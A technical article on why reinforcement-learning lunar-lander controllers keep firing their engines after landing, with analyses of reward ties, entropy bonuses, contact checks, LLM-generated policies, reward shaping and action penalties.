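Without the fuel penalty and the bonus for coming to rest, a lander that stays in place would receive no further reward whether it idles or fires its engines, so the reward would not favor idling over firing.

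Published rewards can come close to this. *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a reward made of changes in distance, speed and angular velocity, plus a term for landing softly and keeping contact with the pad, with no penalty for fuel use. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) goes further, with a lander reward made only of penalties on the craft's state: weighted squares of the horizontal position, the distance from a target height, the tilt, the two velocities and the rate of turn, with by far the heaviest weight on tilt. The formula doesn't include any engine setting. Thrust that moves the craft away from its target still increases the penalty, but thrust too weak to move a standing craft would not.

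When all actions lead to the same reward, training leaves the policy roughly as it was. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of actions that did better than average and lower the probability of those that did worse. If no action does better, the updates have no consistent direction. The behaviour on the pad then comes from other sources, such as the random starting weights, the rules the policy was trained to imitate, or behaviour learned in flight. Sampling noise can also make the policy drift.

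*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds that learners that train a policy and a critic together tend to favor, among equally good policies, those that spread their choices more evenly. A lander that earns the same reward for idling and firing would therefore mix the two, even if it began by idling. The analysis covers simple linear policies with a finite number of states, and it assumes that some optimal policy can get from any state to any other. A landing task that stops when the craft comes to rest fits that assumption only loosely.

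An engineer can easily test whether the reward is the same whatever the controller does after landing by training several copies from different random starts. If it is, the copies should act differently on the pad but similarly during the descent, where the reward does distinguish between actions. Copies can also differ on the pad because only some have found a hidden bonus, but those copies should earn clearly higher returns, whereas the returns match under a true tie.

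One of Yang's comparisons comes close to the indifferent case. It trained PPO using the scores from Yang's own method as the reward. These scores measure progress toward target velocities. On the ground, the targets were the lander's current velocities, so the reward slightly penalized a standing lander for any jolt, gave no reward for idling, and included no bonus for coming to rest. The landers came to rest in 0.1% of episodes without wind and in none with wind. Yang doesn't break down the failures, and many landers may never have reached the ground, so the result is compatible with indifference on the pad but can't establish it.

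### Randomness that the algorithm rewards

Some algorithms add a bonus of their own to the reward, which can change the answer to the return calculation. Maximum-entropy methods, of which soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best known, pay the learner for keeping its choices unpredictable. As Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, set out, such a method maximizes

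$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t))\big)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices in a state, and α sets how much that evenness is worth. The best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action, entropy bonuses included. Tied actions get equal probabilities. On the pad, a true tie would therefore push the lander toward random firing instead of leaving its old habit alone.

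The entropy bonus can also make firing worth more than stopping, even when the reward alone favours stopping. A landed craft that chooses evenly among idling and the two side engines for ever has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, per step. The bonus adds up to about 110α at γ = 0.99, and fuel takes off 2 points. Stopping at once is still worth 78, and it earns no entropy bonus because the choice is certain and the episode soon ends. Endless random firing is therefore worth more once α exceeds about 0.73. At α = 0.01, it is worth only about −1, so stopping is better.

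Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the same conflict in a small artificial task. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one:

- In the good state, a narrow tenth of the possible actions earns 1 point, and the rest lose 20.
- In the bad state, every action loses 1 point, so the agent can act as randomly as it likes.

With α = 1, SAC settled on actions that led to the bad state, while PPO chose correctly. The researchers stress that SAC's behavior is the end result of training and that more exploration would not correct it. Coming to rest has a similar structure because it requires one exact action 25 times, whereas a controller that keeps firing can choose among different actions.

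Their larger experiments had mixed results, as one would expect if randomness is sometimes useful. SAC did worse than PPO at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, but better at three other tasks, including one that required finding a way around a wall. They then trained two value estimates side by side, one with the entropy bonus and one without, and used the one without the bonus wherever the two differed strongly. This improved SAC on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Comparing the two estimates would also be a good test for a landed craft. If firing has a higher value than staying off only in the estimate with the bonus, the cause is the algorithm's objective rather than the environment's reward.

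In Yang's tests, landers controlled by a discrete-action version of SAC never came to rest, with or without wind. Yang reports that the method didn't learn to land at all, so the failure probably began well before touchdown, although the entropy bonus could be responsible.

No published experiment appears to have varied exploration noise or an entropy bonus and then measured what a controller does after reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measure performance on the task itself. One could train landers that differ only in α, or only in how often they act at random, and record the idle probability on the pad and the share of landings that end at rest. This would take little compute. The waiting times and entropy sums above explain how the habit could survive training, but nobody has measured how often it survives for these reasons.

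## Adding a contact check to the rules

If the policy's own rules cause the unwanted firing, the direct fix is to add a contact check, a condition that keeps the engines off when the landing legs are touching the ground. In a hand-written policy, this takes a few lines of code and no training. The check is less reliable if a learning algorithm or a language model keeps changing the policy.

### Why a flight rule stays true on the ground

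A rule causes the habit when its condition describes a lander in flight but remains true after the landing. The hand-written controller in *lunar_lander.py* contains rules of this kind, along with a check that overrides them. In flight it calculates a hover value $h$, for how much upward push the lander needs, and a turn value $a$, for how much it needs to rotate:

$$h = 0.5\,(0.55\,|x| - y) - 0.5\,v_y \qquad\quad a = 0.5\,(\theta^* - \theta) - \omega$$

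The target angle $\theta^*$ is $0.5x + v_x$, limited to between $-0.4$ and $0.4$ radians. The controller fires the main engine if $h$ is larger than both $|a|$ and 0.05. Otherwise, it fires a side engine if $|a|$ is larger than 0.05. If neither condition holds, it does nothing.

The term $0.55\,|x|$ is a target height. It grows with distance from the centre of the pad, so a lander off to one side stays high until it moves closer to the centre. This is sensible in the air, but it can make the main engine fire after landing. For a lander standing upright and motionless on the pad at $x = 0.19$ and $y = 0$, the target height is about 0.10, which gives a hover value of 0.052 and a turn value of 0.048. The hover value is just over the threshold of 0.05, so the main engine fires. Each burst lifts the lander slightly and brings the hover value back under the threshold, and the engine fires again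 as the lander sinks.

Without the check, this would happen to any upright lander resting between $x = 0.182$ and the edge of the pad at $x = 0.2$. Elsewhere the same rules fire a side engine. A lander standing upright on a hill at $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.3$ has a hover value of only 0.015 but a turn value of 0.15. In the version with throttle settings, the side engines need a turn value of only 0.025, which an upright lander on the pad reaches at $x = 0.1$.

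To prevent this, the controller checks whether either leg is touching the ground. If so, it sets $a$ to zero and replaces $h$ with $-0.5\,v_y$. Both values are then zero when the lander is motionless, so no engine fires, wherever it has landed. The main engine can still fire to slow the lander, but only if it is falling faster than about 0.75 metres per second.

For a policy written as an ordered list of rules, the equivalent is two lines at the top:

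1. If either leg is in contact and the vertical velocity reading is below −0.1, fire the main engine.
2. If either leg is in contact, do nothing.

The contact checks have to come first, because the first rule that matches decides the action. At the top of the excerpt from Guo and colleagues' program, they would stop the engine from firing when the lander is resting at $x = 0.15$. They would have no effect at the bottom, because the position rules would already have matched.

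### Silva and Gombolay's "legs down" checks

Silva and Gombolay needed a check for rules that training would go on adjusting. Their method turns a person's decision tree into a neural network of the same shape:

1. Each condition in the tree becomes a node. Its weights $w$ are 1 for the reading that the condition uses and 0 for the rest, and $c$ is the threshold.
2. The node calculates $D = \sigma[\alpha(w \cdot s - c)]$ from the state $s$. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $D$ measures how true the condition is. A larger α makes the switch from false to true sharper.
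3. Each action in the tree becomes a leaf, with a weight of 1 for that action and 0 for the others.
4. The network multiplies the node values along the path to each leaf, using $D$ where the condition should be true and $1 - D$ where it should be false. It scales each leaf's weights by this product and adds up the leaves. A softmax turns the totals into action probabilities.
5. PPO then adjusts all of these numbers, including α and the weights in the leaves.

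The network can also grow. A second copy of it has an extra, randomly set node under every leaf, and the main network gains only the nodes that make the choice of action more decisive.

Silva and Gombolay's landing rules had two phases. High above the ground, the lander kept its angle close to zero, and nearer the surface it kept its vertical speed below 0.2. These rules don't cover a lander that has already landed, which may be why both the tree agent and the LOKI agent kept firing. Silva and Gombolay therefore added checks for whether both legs were down. They tried trees with 10 to 14 decision nodes, using the extra nodes to encourage the agent to do nothing after it landed. Unless a single check is at the root, every branch that can end in an engine firing needs its own, so a tree may need several copies.

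The paper reports little difference in performance between the smaller and larger trees, and it gives no figures for how often landers kept firing after landing, before or after the checks were added. So the experiment doesn't show that the checks worked. A lander that fires until the time limit scores about 120 points less than one that rests at once, so stopping such firing should have noticeably raised the average if it was common. Perhaps the firing was rare or usually stopped after a few seconds, or perhaps the checks failed to stop it. The scores also varied so much between runs that they could have hidden a moderate improvement.

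The check is even weaker for the LOKI agent. It adds examples of a landed craft doing nothing to what the agent imitates in its first 300 episodes. The agent's network does not contain the check, and later training can undo what the agent learned from the examples.

### A check that is only 62% true

There is a more specific reason to doubt the checks, which follows from the formula for a node. Silva and Gombolay started training with α = 1. Their paper doesn't give the threshold for a contact flag, but 0.5 is the natural choice for a reading that is either 0 or 1. When the leg is on the ground, the node then gives

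$$D = \sigma[1 \times (1 - 0.5)] \approx 0.62$$

Even when the sensor reports contact with certainty, the network treats the condition as only 62% true. If one node checks the left leg and another checks the right, the path to the idle leaf gets a weight of only 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38.

The softmax then makes the action probabilities even more equal. The table gives the idle probability for a lander with both legs down, assuming that whatever doesn't reach the idle leaf reaches one that fires a side engine.

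| Check | Share reaching the idle leaf | Idle probability without the softmax | Idle probability with the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node, α = 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 35% |
| Two nodes, α = 1 | 0.39 | 39% | 28% |
| Two nodes, α = 10 | 0.99 | 99% | 47% |
| Two nodes, α = 10, idle weight raised to 5 | 0.99 | not applicable | 98% |

In the second row, firing the side engine is more likely than idling, even though both legs are down and both checks are "true". The third row shows that sharper nodes alone don't fix this, because the softmax gives idling a probability of only about 48% even when the idle leaf is fully certain, as long as that leaf's weight is 1.

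The table has a column without the softmax because Silva and Gombolay's paper omits that step from both its worked example and the algorithm in its appendix.

Which version the code follows makes little difference to the habit of firing after landing. If every burst restarts the timer, the lander needs 25 idle steps in a row to come to rest. The average wait for such a run is about 370,000 steps when 62% of steps are idle and hundreds of billions when 35% are, both far longer than an episode of 1,000 steps. At 98%, the wait is about 33 steps.

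These figures describe the network before training. PPO can raise α and the idle weight, and the trained policies did move well away from their starting rules. But training may not strengthen the check, because a lander that almost never comes to rest provides little signal for doing so.

Starting with a strong check is safer. An engineer can set α to 10 or more in the contact nodes and give the idle leaf a weight of about 5. One node can also test both legs together by adding the two flags and comparing the sum with 1.5, which avoids multiplying two uncertain values. A stricter option is to exclude the contact nodes and their idle leaf from training. That gives up some of the exploration that Silva and Gombolay wanted from soft nodes, but there is little worth exploring after landing.

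Other trainable rules avoid the weak flag by design. *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning* (Bueff and Belle, 2023) builds policies for tasks including Lunar Lander from logic rules that training can adjust. A yes-or-no feature enters a rule as exactly 0 or 1, and only continuous readings such as speed pass through a sigmoid, which a constant can sharpen. The uncertainty is instead in a membership weight $m$ between 0 and 1, which sets how fully a condition belongs to a rule. If a rule for firing the engine includes the condition "not in contact", a touchdown multiplies the rule's output by $1 - m$. The rule switches off when $m$ is near 1 but keeps half its strength when $m$ is 0.5, so the engineer has to read the learned weight as well as the rule.

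### Contact rules written through language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to turn plain-English landing advice into trainable policies. The prompt in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* is a plain-English description of the simulator's hand-written controller. In that description, the side engines stay off once the lander is on the ground, and use of the main engine after contact depends on vertical speed. GPT-4o turned the description into a network with 15 parameters, and training fitted them to recorded landings.

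The generated code computes a value that is 1 while both legs are in the air and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the two side-engine scores by it. The value doesn't depend on any trainable number, so training can't make it drift from 0 or 1, which is a clear advantage over a node that starts at 0.62.

A score of zero still doesn't forbid an action. For a lander at rest, firing any of the three engines scores 0, and idling scores a learned constant that starts at 0.1. A controller that always takes the highest-scoring action will idle as long as the constant stays above zero. If the controller instead picks actions at random through a softmax, it idles only 27% of the time at the starting value, and the constant would have to rise to about 5.7 for it to idle 99% of the time. The same constant applies in flight, so raising it also makes the lander less likely to fire its engines there, unless training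 scales up the other weights to match.

With ten recorded landings, the fitted policies succeeded in 89.1% of episodes on average, compared with 89.0% for the controller they imitated. A version that a researcher coded by hand from the same prompt reached 88.0%. If success means a landing that ended at rest, at most about 11% of episodes can have ended with an engine firing on the ground until time ran out. The study doesn't measure firing after landing separately. Its success rate also can't show how much the written rule helped stop the engines, because the recorded landings also included examples of idling on the ground.

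In *InterPReT*, the same three researchers (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) then tested whether people without training in machine learning could supply the rules. They had 34 people teach a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations, and the other half could also type instructions, which GPT-5 mini turned into the structure of the policy. The lander appears only as a worked example in the prompt. One instruction in that example is to use just the main engine, to slow down, once the lander touches the ground, and the accompanying code has the same multiplying switch.

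The group that could give instructions reached a similar speed on the training track with about 44% less demonstration data, and its policies did better on new tracks. The instructions were short, at 55 tokens per person on average, about a tenth of what the earlier system needed. That is encouraging for the general approach, but there are two reasons for caution about stop rules:

- The track is a loop, and the participants mostly asked the car to stay on the road and slow down for corners. None of this tests whether people remember to say what a machine should do once it has finished.
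- Zhu and colleagues use instructions only to build the structure, while the demonstrations set every weight. An instruction to go faster than the demonstrations has no effect. A stop rule should therefore become a hard switch in the structure, and someone should check the code to see that it did.

Leaving the language model to fill the gap looks risky. When Zhu and colleagues had it design the racing policy without human instructions, the policy did worse in every test condition.

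### How later changes wear the check away

A check that works today can fail after the next round of improvement. The clearest example comes from MLES, the system in which Hu and colleagues had a language model evolve control programs. For Lunar Lander the starting program was the simulator's hand-written controller, contact check included. GPT-4o mini then had 2,000 requests in which to improve it, and the system scored each candidate on five training landings:

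$$\text{score} = 0.6\,\frac{R}{200} + 0.2\left(1 - \min\left(\frac{C}{100},\,1\right)\right) + 0.2\,S$$

where $R$ is the average return, $C$ the fuel used and $S$ the share of successful landings. A score above 1 means that every landing succeeded. The starting program scored 0.629 and the evolved programs averaged 1.090, ahead of PPO at 1.032. On ten test landings the evolved programs scored 0.819 and PPO 0.846.

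The best evolved program still has a branch for contact, and it still sets the turn value to zero, so the side engines stay off. The change is in the hover value. The original controller replaces it after contact. The evolved program keeps the flight calculation and subtracts a further braking term:

| | Hand-written controller | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Hover value after contact | $-0.5\,v_y$ | $1.3\,(0.3\lvert x\rvert + 0.7\,v_y^2 - y) - 0.8\,v_y$ |
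| Main engine fires above | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lander at rest, $x = 0.3$, $y = 0$ | 0, so idle | 0.117, so the main engine fires |

The evolved program uses a target height again, so it can again fire the main engine after landing. When the lander is at rest, the engine fires whenever $y$ is less than $0.3\,|x| - 0.077$. At pad height, it fires at any position more than about 0.26 from the centre. On lower ground it can fire closer to the centre, and the terrain beside the pad is as likely to be below the pad as above it.

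When a lander rests on the pad, its hover value reaches only 0.078, so the engine stays off. This probably explains why training didn't remove the fault. A program that lands on the pad in all five training runs never reaches the states where the check fails. If the fault had appeared in training, the score would have dropped sharply, because a lander that never comes to rest loses the 100-point bonus and usually isn't counted as a "success".

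Anyone checking a program like this has to work through the arithmetic, because the comments can be incomplete or misleading. The comment beside the new braking term accurately describes a stronger reduction of vertical speed but leaves out the term that came back. The comment beside the zeroed turn value describes the line as keeping the lander upright, although the line switches off the correction that would do so.

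Training can also weaken a check in a network. In the strategy game StarCraft II, Silva and Gombolay observed that starting trees with too many parameters often seemed to degrade quickly, presumably because many small changes add up. Each contact node adds more parameters that training can change. Silva and Gombolay's growth procedure could also replace an idle leaf with new nodes.

The practical defence is to test the check after every change. Trying out one program in MLES takes about 4.5 seconds of simulated flying. Running the program on a dozen landed states, including some off the pad, would take almost no time, and the system could reject any program that fires an engine in any of them.

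### One leg or two, bounces and brakes

The check also needs a definition of contact, and each option has a drawback. The hand-written controller switches off the side engines as soon as either leg touches the ground, so a lander that comes down tilted and spinning on one leg can't correct its rotation. Waiting for both legs keeps the side engines available for longer, and it seems safe at first because a lander in this simulator can't normally come to rest on one leg without toppling.

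The contact flags aren't fully reliable, though. The ground in *lunar_lander.py* consists of separate straight segments, and the code clears a leg's flag whenever that leg loses contact with any one of them. A leg that slides over a joint touches the new segment before it leaves the old one, so its flag can drop to 0 while the leg is still standing on the ground. One of these joints is at the exact centre of the pad. A check that requires both flags would then fail on a lander that has landed perfectly well. (Such a lander would also fall outside the set of landed states $L$ defined earlier, so a tester should include some states with only one flag set.)

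One compromise is to let a side engine fire after first contact only while the lander is rotating. Rotation is a better test than tilt, because a lander resting on a slope stays tilted but has no angular velocity. The angular velocity threshold must not be too low, because firing a side engine also rotates the lander, and one burst could trigger another in the opposite direction.

Bouncing causes a different problem. When the legs leave the ground, the flags clear and the flight rules take over again. The lander needs them after a high bounce, but after a tiny hop near the edge of the pad they bring back the target height and fire the main engine on a lander that would have settled by itself. Keeping the engines off permanently after the first touch would prevent this firing, but a lander that bounced high would then fall without power. Waiting a few steps before switching between the two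 sets of rules is better, but it requires some memory. The programs in Hu and colleagues' system receive the previous state as well as the current one, which is enough to ignore a gap of a single step.

How much braking the lander needs after contact depends on how fast it touches down. Yang could set the targets to favour leaving every engine off after the first touch because the descent aims for a touchdown at 0.8 metres per second, below the speed that would wreck the lander. A policy that lands faster needs the brake. In the two generated policies, the brake also has to outscore the constant for idling, so a larger constant makes idling more certain but the brake slower to act. At the starting values in the InterPReT example, the main engine fires only when the lander is falling faster than about 1.5 metres per second.

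Cutting all thrust at first contact is not enough for some vehicles, because it would remove whatever control could still steady a rocket that lands at a poor angle. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* counts some touchdowns as successful even though it reports that the rocket's attitude raises serious concerns about whether it would stay upright. On real spacecraft, the contact signal can also be false.

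## Changing the reward: shaping terms and action costs

Engineers usually change a neural network's behaviour by changing the reward and training it again, because it has no list of rules to which they could add a contact check. They often use reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to guide learning. Some shaping terms can't remove a residual action, however large they are, and others can create a new one.

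### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which terms a designer can safely add. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called a potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policies are best. The proof works by cancelling terms. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the discounted sum of the added terms over $T$ steps:

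$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and the last. The last term vanishes, either because the potential of a terminal state is zero by definition or, in an episode that never ends, because $\gamma^T$ goes to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the episode started, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

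Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The same cancellation applies to single actions. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) derives that shaping changes the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$ from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't change how firing on the pad compares with idling. Potential-based shaping therefore can't help when the original reward makes firing worth as much as idling, or more.

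Potential-based shaping might help a lander that has never discovered the bonus for coming to rest. Suppose Φ is 4 points for each consecutive step a landed craft has stayed still, up to 25 steps. (The reward code can keep this count even though it isn't part of the policy's input.) The first idle step then earns almost 4 points, and firing the engine after ten still steps loses 40. The learner no longer has to stay idle for 25 steps in a row before it gets any reward for stopping.

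This help is temporary. Klassen notes that the identity for $Q$ holds for every policy, including bad ones. For a lander that idles half the time, replacing one burst with an idle step is worth about 0.03 points in the long run without shaping. Shaping doesn't change that, because the lander will probably lose the 4 points again at its next burst.

Shaping does change the learner's early estimates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose value estimates start out higher by Φ. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start, which can help only until its estimates catch up with its actual behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming the same equivalence for every learning rule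 or for neural networks.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, for a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. But they were much less sensitive to scale, which helps an engineer who has to guess how large to make a term.

A correct potential can also mislead a learner at first. In a grid world with lava, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses potentials that are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they are zero, so any step that ends the episode earns a positive shaping reward, even a step into the lava. With a potential based on distance, an agent halfway to the goal gets 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step forward. The total shaping over an episode is the same for death and success, so only the task's own reward separates them. The lander's Φ is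 also negative for most of the flight, and rewriting its reward in the exact form of the theorem would cause the same problem with crashes.

### Riding in circles and touching the ball

Klassen uses the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal to show what other bonuses can do. The rider loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a rider who keeps going forward and back gains 1 point per round trip and scores more by never arriving.

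The potential-based version gives each place a score that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added a shaping term.

This happened in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), which Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

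Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a case that looks more like the lander's. A designer wants a robot to score soccer goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, collecting the reward for each touch, and never tries to score. A lander that earned points for every new leg contact and lost none for lifting off would have the same incentive to bounce.

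### The lander's own shaping term

Lunar Lander's reward is already built from a potential, the simulator's own score Φ. But the code pays $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, without the discount factor. The difference from the theorem's version is easy to write down:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The expression in brackets is true potential-based shaping, so it can't change which policy is best, but the last term can, and it is zero only when γ = 1.

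For a lander standing at the centre of the pad, Φ is 20, all of it from the legs. At γ = 0.99, the last term adds 0.2 points a step, or a discounted total of 20 points if the lander stands there forever. At 1.5 metres from the centre, Φ is 5 and the term adds 0.05 points a step. For a lander hovering upright directly above the pad, halfway up the screen, Φ is about −41, so the term subtracts about 0.4 points a step.

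The extra term therefore rewards a lander for being down and near the centre. A standing lander gets the same reward from this term whether or not an engine fires, so the term doesn't cause it to keep firing on the spot.

The reward also departs from the theorem at the end of the episode. True potential-based shaping would subtract the lander's final Φ when the episode ended. In the code, the 100 points for coming to rest replace the last step's reward, so the lander keeps whatever Φ it has built up. A lander that rests at the centre keeps 15 points more than one that rests 1.5 metres away, even at γ = 1, so an undiscounted learner can gain by sliding along the pad after touchdown. This is reasonable, since a designer would want landings near the centre to score higher, but it means the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this reward.

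Designers often leave out the discount factor. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, states that its own generated rewards omit it and so carry no guarantee.

### Ten points for staying down

The leg terms in Φ are the part of the reward aimed most directly at behaviour after touchdown, because a leg's 10 points are lost if it lifts off again. According to the Farama Foundation, these terms were added in version 1 of the environment.

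With discounting, the lander loses more points the longer a hop lasts. If both legs leave the ground for a single step, it loses 20 points and gets back 19.8 on the next step, for a net loss of 0.2. A one-second hop loses about 8 points. The term therefore discourages long hops but has little effect on short ones, and it does not penalize firing a side engine when both legs stay on the ground.

*Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* lists among its goals that the lander should not take off again after landing. A lander that shuffles on the pad never takes off, so it meets this goal, and it can also earn *hasLanded*, the paper's reward term for a soft landing that keeps contact.

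Taken literally, the printed formula could also reward a landed craft at every step, because *hasLanded* depends only on the current state, while the other three terms measure changes from one step to the next. This would favor controllers that delay bringing the craft to rest. The code may well handle this differently, so it is worth checking the code before copying the formula.

### How large a penalty on ground firing can be

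The direct approach is to subtract a penalty $q$ for every step on which an engine fires while the legs are on the ground. This penalty isn't potential-based, and shouldn't be, because the aim is to change which actions are worth taking. The figures below are calculations from the published code.

The standard penalty of 0.03 points for a side-engine burst is hard for the learner to detect among the much larger changes in Φ. With $q$ = 0.3, the penalty rises to 0.33 and is much easier to detect. It also gives the learner more reward for partial progress. A landed craft that increases its idling from half the time to three quarters gains about 10 points instead of about 2.

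If 0.3 is good, 3 might seem better. But the learner pays the penalty only if it lands, and early in training it doesn't yet know how to stop firing. For a policy that fires on half its steps, the long-run cost of the penalty is

$$\frac{0.5\,q}{1-\gamma} = 50\,q \quad\text{at } \gamma = 0.99$$

Touching down with both legs earns 20 points. If the penalty is larger than that, the learner may score higher by staying in the air.

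Hovering also loses points, because the lander has to fire its main engine to stay up. Based on the masses and forces in *lunar_lander.py*, it has to fire on about 57% of steps, which loses 0.17 points a step, or about 17 points in the long run. The table compares hovering just above the pad with touching down and then firing a side engine half the time.

| Penalty per burst | Long-run cost of the penalty | Touch down and keep firing | Hover |
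|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.5 | −17 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 3.5 | −17 |
| 0.6 | 30 | −11.5 | −17 |
| 0.8 | 40 | −21.5 | −17 |

(The third column includes 1.5 points for side-engine fuel.)

Hovering becomes better than touching down at a penalty of about 0.71. At 0.6, touching down is still slightly better, but only because hovering burns fuel. If one touchdown in ten ends in a crash, which is optimistic for a controller early in training, the threshold drops to about 0.53 and a penalty of 0.6 is too large. With the same leg points but no deduction for fuel, the threshold would be 0.4.

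The limit also depends on how often the lander fires and on the discount factor. For a lander that fires on every step, the limit is 0.34. At γ = 0.999, the limit is lower, about 0.35 for a lander that fires half the time and 0.16 for one that fires on every step, because future penalties count for more while the points for the legs stay the same.

A penalty that works in one training setup may not carry over to another. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on the throttle version of the lander over a fine grid, pairing each reward weight with the discount factor and two other training settings. They found that the weights and settings depended on each other to varying degrees. They also scored the trained landers on landing time, separately from the reward. Anyone tuning a penalty should likewise compare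 candidates on ground firing, crashes and hovering rather than on return, because returns calculated with different penalties aren't comparable.

A penalty of 0.1 to 0.3 looks like a reasonable start at γ = 0.99. The engineer can raise it once the lander idles on most steps, because the lander then rarely incurs it. If the lander needs its main engine to brake after contact, the penalty can apply to the side engines alone, although a few bursts at 0.3 each would reduce the reward far less than a crash. The engineer could also add a penalty for running out of time, which would make hovering less attractive.

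Rewarding the lander for idle steps on the ground is a riskier alternative. These rewards end when the lander comes to rest, but firing one burst every 25 steps prolongs them by keeping the episode going. At γ = 0.99, this earns a higher return than resting once the reward for an idle step exceeds about 1 point. Without discounting, and with 700 steps left, the threshold is only about 0.16. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings.

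A student's project log, BASIS Independent's *Week 5* (2026), gives an example of a fuel penalty that was too weak. A simulated spacecraft had learned to reach roughly the right orbit, but it thrust through the whole episode when two short burns would have been enough. Draining the tank subtracted only about 9 points from its reward, while an efficient episode earned about 246. The student raised the fuel penalty from 10 to 75, so that draining the tank subtracted about 65 points, and also changed several other reward terms.

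The next version still spread small burns over the second half of the episode. Two clean burns appeared only after the student also doubled a bonus for firing at the right points of the orbit and made the training updates smaller. Because the student changed several things at once, it's impossible to say how much the fuel penalty contributed, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

### Costs on the size of actions and on changes in them

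Many controllers set a throttle or a torque instead of choosing between on and off. Their residual action is often a jitter around the target, and two natural penalties to try are one on the size of each action and one on how much the action changes from step to step.

A penalty on action size usually subtracts a multiple of the squared action from the reward. Another of Yang's experiments shows its effect indirectly. In the task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and the standard reward penalizes squared torque. On the standard arm, SAC trained on that reward succeeded in 98.7% of episodes with a control energy (the sum of squared torques) below 2. Yang's own method, which has no such penalty, succeeded in 99.2% of episodes with a control energy of 4.5. The two methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference in energy.

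A penalty on the squared action gives little incentive to remove small leftover actions, because an action a tenth as large is penalized a hundredth as much. With a penalty on the absolute value, reducing the action by a given amount lowers the penalty by the same amount however small the action already is.

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduces CAPS, a method for reducing changes in action. Its first example is a simple task in which an agent observes its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move. The ideal action equals the distance, so a perfect agent arrives in one step and then does nothing. Trained agents instead switched between pushing hard one way and pushing hard the other, and oscillated around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn this behavior early in training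 and then can't escape it.

CAPS subtracts two terms from the quantity that the learner maximizes:

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda_T$, penalizes different actions on consecutive steps. The second, weighted by $\lambda_S$, penalizes different actions in nearly identical states, where $\bar s_t$ is a slightly disturbed copy of $s_t$. Neither term is part of the reward. Mysore and colleagues argue that rewards are an unreliable way to teach fine details of behaviour, because they affect the policy only through the learner's rough estimate of future returns.

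On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier controller trained on carefully tuned rewards. This is strong evidence that much of the earlier controller's activity was unnecessary. But the drone was following a pilot's commands in flight, so the experiment didn't test how either controller behaves after completing a task.

The researchers also trained agents on the throttle version of Lunar Lander, 11 for each entry below. Lower numbers in the last two columns mean a smoother control signal.

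| Algorithm | Return without CAPS | Return with CAPS | Roughness without CAPS | Roughness with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 217 | 182 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| TD3 | 271 | 270 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| SAC | 278 | 282 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| PPO | 169 | 141 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

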